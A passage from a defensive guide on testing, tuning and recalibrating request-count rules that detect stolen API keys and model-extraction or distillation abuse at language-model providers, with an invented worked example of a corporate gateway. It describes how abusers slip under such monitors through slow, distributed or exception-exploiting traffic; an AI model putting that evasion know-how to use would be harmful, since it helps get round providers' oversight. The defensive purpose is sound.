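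## Testing a rule and keeping it tuned

Before anyone acts on a rule's alerts, its owner should find out how it behaves on real traffic. A sensible order is:

1. Define the abuse.
2. Clean the baseline.
3. Choose thresholds on older data.
4. Measure the results on newer data.
5. Run the rule silently, recording alerts without acting on them.
6. Switch on responses, starting with the mildest.

### Testing on past traffic

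Abuse should be defined so that an analyst can check for it without looking at the request count. One such definition is use of a key by somebody other than its owner, which the owner can confirm. If abuse were defined as "excessive use", every alert would be correct by definition.

Cleaning the baseline means removing confirmed abuse, load tests and outages that caused mass retries. Even a little abuse left in the baseline can hide more of the same kind. The owner should keep the confirmed abuse in a separate file for testing detection.

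With twelve weeks of logs, the owner could choose thresholds on the first eight and test them on the last four. A random split would put parts of the same busy week in both sets and make the rule look more reliable than it is. The newest weeks may also lack labels. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes leaving out the latest 60 days because cardholders take time to notice and dispute a charge. A stolen API key may similarly go unnoticed until the monthly bill arrives.

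Newer data gives a fair test only the first time it is used. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a rule that would each average 10 false alerts a week. In a one-week test, the luckiest version will typically show four or five, and the engineer will probably choose it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* acknowledges that some of its results came from repeatedly using the same test weeks, and that one final evaluation with frozen settings only partly corrects for this. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* used locked predictions in its study of production traffic and counted only results from held-out periods. One prediction remained untested because those periods contained no real group to test it on.

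Backtesting, or running a rule on old logs, is harder for rules that count requests than for rules that check each request separately. Lithic's *Backtesting Authorization Rules*, which covers card payments, says that customers generally can't backtest velocity rules (the card industry's version of rate rules) unless Lithic happened to calculate the necessary totals at the time. A count depends on every earlier request in the window, so the logs need the time and credential of each one. Lithic also warns that its backtests leave out payments that another party had already refused. Similarly, logs that omit requests refused by a rate limit understate how fast a program was sending them.

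### Running the rule silently

AWS's *Operationalizing*, a guide to the company's web firewall, recommends starting every rule in "count" mode, which records matches but blocks nothing. It suggests running the rules this way on production traffic for one to two weeks, because test environments have less traffic and variety. Rules that matched nothing, or only obvious attacks, go live first. Cisco's *Tuning*, a guide to filters for language models, also starts with an "observe" phase.

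Two weeks is a short test for a rule meant to raise few alerts. If a 14-day silent run produces no false alerts, the true false-alert rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as 1.5 a week. A job that runs once a month has slightly less than an even chance of running during the test.

Silent alerts can also overstate the future workload. AWS notes that count mode usually produces more matches than live operation, because a request that would have been blocked goes on to match later rules. Similarly, an account that nobody stops can trigger a request-count alert in every window.

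Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, recommends starting with a high threshold and lowering it in steps. During a silent run, recording alerts at the lowest threshold being considered is quicker, because the same logs also show which alerts each higher threshold would have raised.

Microsoft suggests basing a rate limit for web traffic on the 90th or 95th percentile of past request counts. In its example, the maximum was 459 requests in five minutes, and this method gives a limit of 120 to 150. If used as a detection threshold, the 95th percentile would produce about 14 flags a day for an address that is active all day.

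A silent run would also quickly expose a problem with one query in *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025), a Microsoft blog post with queries for finding misuse of AI services. The query counts suspicious signs, including more than 50 requests in a week, an average of more than 20 requests an hour, and more than 30 percent of requests over 4,000 tokens. Suppose a programmer's coding assistant makes 60 calls an hour through five eight-hour workdays, most of them over 4,000 tokens. If those calls appear in the logs, the programmer shows all three signs, and the query labels the activity "High - Attack Pattern". Raae_ and Chavarria mark the query's numbers as adjustable but report no false alarm or detection rates.

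Measured results are rare in this kind of guidance, but Elastic published a small test from June 2026. The rule it tested looks for suspicious downloads to cloud servers and sends whatever passes its filters to a language model for judgment. Over seven days, only three destinations reached the model, which classified two as harmless and one as suspicious. The testers switched off the last filter to see all three verdicts, which is a good habit for any silent run. However, three cases mostly show that the software works, and Elastic doesn't report whether the earlier filters removed any real attacks.

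### Estimating detection from a few cases

Most companies have few confirmed cases of abuse, so they can estimate a rule's detection rate only roughly. If a rule catches 9 of 10 cases, the estimate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 percent to over 99 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, the rule would catch 9 or more of 10 cases only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the rule would catch 9 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time.

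| Cases caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten accounts from one campaign probably behave alike, so they are closer to one case than to ten. Known incidents were often noticed because they were large, so a volume rule will tend to do better on them than on the incidents nobody found.

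The owner can add cases by inserting labelled test traffic. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) models distillation accounts day by day. The accounts begin with setup and warm-up phases, when their harmless traffic looks like a casual user's, and only later probe and extract. Test traffic that begins at full speed would therefore make detection look faster than it is. The tests should also include slow campaigns and campaigns spread across several credentials. Elastic says its 500-call rule will miss both.

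A detector can flag artificial accounts because of how they were built rather than for abusive behavior. The abusive accounts in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* drew prompts from a whole pool, so they stuck to a topic less than real people do. In one comparison, harmless prompts assembled the same way ranked above normal traffic 88 percent of the time, so the detector was partly responding to how the researchers had built the accounts. Adding harmless artificial accounts alongside the abusive ones reveals this problem.

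Neither method finds abuse that nobody has thought of. To find it, analysts have to review a random sample of accounts below the threshold. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to use this sample to calculate an upper limit on the number of missed cases. Adding a sample of flagged accounts also gives a lower limit on the detection rate. The sample from below the threshold has to be separate from the data used to design the rule.

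The limits can be very wide. In the earlier example with 10,000 accounts, the rule caught 40 abusers and missed 10 among 9,761 unflagged accounts. If analysts reviewed 300 of those unflagged accounts at random, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each, they would have a 73 percent chance of finding no abusers. Finding none would let them conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rule missed fewer than about 97 abusers, so its detection rate could be anywhere above 29 percent.

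If most missed abusers are just below the threshold, it helps to sample more heavily there. Analysts could review one in five of the 1,000 busiest unflagged accounts and one in 100 of the rest, 288 accounts in all. Each abuser found would count as 5 in the first group and 100 in the second. Because a single discovery in the second group would add 100 to the estimated number of missed abusers, the estimate still needs a confidence interval.

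### How labels mislead

Analysts usually investigate only flagged accounts. Suppose a team has looked only at accounts that send more than 2,000 requests a day. Every abuser it has confirmed is above 2,000, so the threshold appears to catch all of them. Lowering it to 1,000 appears to create more work without catching more abusers, because the team has never labelled an abuser between 1,000 and 2,000.

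Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes can misrepresent a system's performance. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns AI-produced labels in statistical studies, explains that false positives take little work to measure because the flagged group is small, but misses can be found only by reading unflagged items.

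Acting on alerts distorts the labels further. Manapat describes a fraud model that Stripe retrained after a year, with the same method and the same amount of data. The retrained model did much worse, mainly because the first model had been blocking payments, and Stripe couldn't find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Bans have a similar effect on API logs. If a provider bans an account after two hours at 300 requests an hour, the day's total is only 600. An engineer who compared daily totals would conclude that abusers send few requests. Comparing hourly rates from before the ban avoids this mistake.

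Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the cut-off, and 5 percent of those go through. Fraud turns up in 4,000 of these 5,000 payments, which suggests that about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the cut-off, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89 percent. A provider that suspends accounts automatically could similarly leave a random one in 20 of the flagged accounts active and watch them closely. This is reasonable for suspected distillation, but not for a stolen key, because the key's owner would be charged for the thief's requests.

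Analysts also need a label for cases they can't decide. If 100 alerts lead to 20 confirmed abusers, 50 cleared customers and 30 customers who never reply, precision is between 20 and 50 percent. Labeling the 30 as abusers would put precision at 50 percent, and a rule trained on those labels would partly select for customers who don't answer email.

### When normal traffic changes

A threshold goes out of date as customers change how they use the API. This is called drift, and three kinds of event are especially likely to cause it.

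- **Model launches.** Customers run their evaluation suites on the new model, which causes a burst of requests. If they adopt it, response lengths and the number of calls per task may change permanently. The launch week should stay out of the baseline, but the rule should keep running.
- **Price changes.** If a provider halves its price, a daily cost threshold of $100 allows twice as many requests as before. The owner can recalculate past usage at the new price before the change takes effect, though customers may also buy more once it does.
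- **New agent products.** Agents make more model calls per message than chat does. At the averages Arya and colleagues measured, moving a fifth of a company's messages from chat to a research agent would raise total calls by 55 percent with no increase in messages.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* warns that drift can make a fixed baseline outdated and recommends regular recalibration, but doesn't test how well this works. For anomaly detection on API traffic, Google Cloud recommends at least 2 weeks of history and preferably 12. It also says the model can account for a holiday only if the history includes that holiday in an earlier year, so 12 weeks is too short for that.

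Several signals suggest that a rule needs recalibrating:

| Signal | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The median count rises along with the highest counts | Most customers have changed their habits |
| Only the highest counts rise | A few new heavy users, or abuse |
| New alerts share a model or client program | A launch or a software update |
| Analysts clear a growing share of alerts | The threshold has become too low |
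| Alerts almost stop | The threshold has become too high, or logs are missing |

Recalibration can also loosen a rule until it misses abuse, if the baseline includes abusive traffic. One safeguard is to end the baseline four weeks before the present, which gives analysts time to find abuse and remove it. Another is to leave out any flagged account until somebody has cleared it. A third is to require approval before a threshold rises by more than, say, 10 percent in a month. Twelve increases of 10 percent would still more than triple the threshold in a year, so the rule's owner should also compare the threshold with its value a year earlier.

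Sumo Logic suggests running two versions of a Bedrock rule, one with a short baseline at low severity and one with a longer baseline at higher severity. It proposes this for detecting activity new to an account, but the approach also suits request counts, because a slow increase that has already raised the short baseline can still stand out against the long one.

### A worked example: 2,000 staff accounts and 40 connectors

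The company in this example, its traffic and its test results are invented. Its staff and software reach language models through a central gateway, and the company wants to find stolen credentials and programs stuck in loops. It has twelve weeks of cleaned logs and uses eight for choosing thresholds and four for testing.

The gateway counts requests for each staff account, across all its keys, and for each connector. Staff accounts share one set of thresholds because many have little history. Connectors differ too much to share thresholds, so the gateway compares each one with its own average. For hourly counts, it keeps separate averages for working hours and for nights and weekends.

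**Windows.** An hourly count should catch loops and heavy theft, and a daily count should catch steadier use.

The gateway measures prompt diversity in every window that exceeds its count threshold. It takes a random sample of 300 requests, removes resent text, masks names and numbers, and calculates the effective number of groups. The normal range for staff is 20 to 250, and each connector has its own range. An alert requires both a high count and diversity outside the normal range.

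The company multiplies the number of checks by the two shares it measured in the first eight weeks. On average, staff are active for 30 hours a week over 5 days, and idle periods don't count as checks.

| Unit and window | Count threshold | Checks a week | Share over threshold | Share of those with unusual diversity | Alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff account, hour | 300 | 60,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 6.0 |
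| Staff account, day | 1,500 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Connector, hour | 4 × its average, at least 300 | 6,720 | 0.1% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Connector, day | 1.5 × its average, at least 300 | 280 | 1% | 20% | 0.6 |

The total is about 13 alerts a week, or six and a half hours of work at half an hour each. The staff threshold of 300 requests an hour is the rate of two and a half coding assistants running without a pause, so ordinary programmers should rarely reach it.

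In the four test weeks the rule raises 58 alerts against an expected 52, a difference well within chance. The company then replays its three past incidents. The rule catches all of them, but with so few incidents this shows only that the detection rate is probably above 29 percent. Next the company adds 20 simulated thefts to copies of real accounts' logs. The rule catches 18, which gives an interval of 68 to 99 percent for the detection rate. In the two it misses, the thief adds about 200 requests a day to a staff account. The interval applies only to this mixture of tests. If half the simulated thefts had been that slow, the rule would have caught far fewer.

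Almost every alert will still be false. Reviewing 13 alerts a week at $25 each costs about $17,000 a year, and the company may suffer only one or two thefts in that time. But the rule is worth the money if a stolen key can cost $100,000 a day.

An analyst messages the account's owner, who can usually say at once whether the traffic is genuine. If a staff account passes 1,500 requests in an hour with unusually diverse prompts, the gateway slows it to 300 an hour until the owner replies. The gateway never slows a connector automatically, because that would affect everyone who uses it. Instead, it alerts the team responsible for the connector. The company runs the rule for two weeks without sending messages or slowing accounts, then only sends messages for another two weeks, and finally allows the gateway to slow accounts.

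### Revising the rule after a nightly job triggers it

A month later, one connector starts a legitimate job that runs between 2 and 4 every morning and writes delivery updates for 6,000 orders from a single template. It normally averages 200 requests an hour at night and 10,000 a day.

During the job it sends 3,200 requests an hour, against a threshold of 800, and the effective number of groups falls to about 1.5. The daily total of 16,000 requests also exceeds the threshold of 15,000, and the day's effective number of groups is about 40 instead of the usual 120 to 240. The rule therefore raises three alerts a night, and the weekly total of alerts rises from 13 to 34.

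Waiting for the baseline to adjust would make things worse. The job adds 42,000 requests a week to the 118 night and weekend hours, which raises their hourly average from 200 to about 556 and the threshold from 800 to about 2,220. The job would still exceed the threshold, and a thief could add 2,000 requests in any other night hour without triggering an alert.

Merging the three alerts into one a night is a good first step. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 million alerts from network rules at two organisations. In a group of nine rules for the same vulnerability, limiting repeated alerts cut unnecessary ones by an estimated 99 percent. Writing exceptions for known harmless traffic had no significant effect in any group, perhaps because few rules had any. But merging still leaves seven pointless alerts a week, so this job also needs an exception.

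AWS advises customers who are starting out to write broad exceptions first and refine them later, but they may never get around to refining them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87 percent of exceptions were still in force three years later. The paper suggests that an exception stops the alerts that would prompt somebody to reconsider it. Each Sigma rule applies to one log entry at a time and has no count threshold, but exceptions to a counting rule suppress alerts in the same way.

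They also found that any program could satisfy 64 percent of the file-path exceptions by choosing the right filename. The equivalent mistake here would be to exempt all requests tagged "nightly-job", since anyone with a working key could add that tag.

The company instead gives the job its own credential, with four conditions:

- The credential works only between 2 and 5 a.m.
- More than 7,000 requests in a night raise an alert.
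- An effective number of groups above 2 raises an alert.
- The exception expires after 60 days.

The connector's other traffic keeps its old thresholds and baseline. Someone who stole the new credential could add about 670 varied requests a night, or about 40,000 over the 60 days, without pushing the effective number above 2. More requests from the same template could fit under the ceiling, but they would be of little use to anyone else.

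Before switching over, the company replays the logs and the 20 simulated thefts through the revised rule, then runs it silently beside the old one for two weeks. When the 60 days are up, the job's owner has to confirm that the company still needs the job. If the owner doesn't, the job's requests count towards the connector's ordinary total again, and if the job is still running, it triggers an alert the next night.
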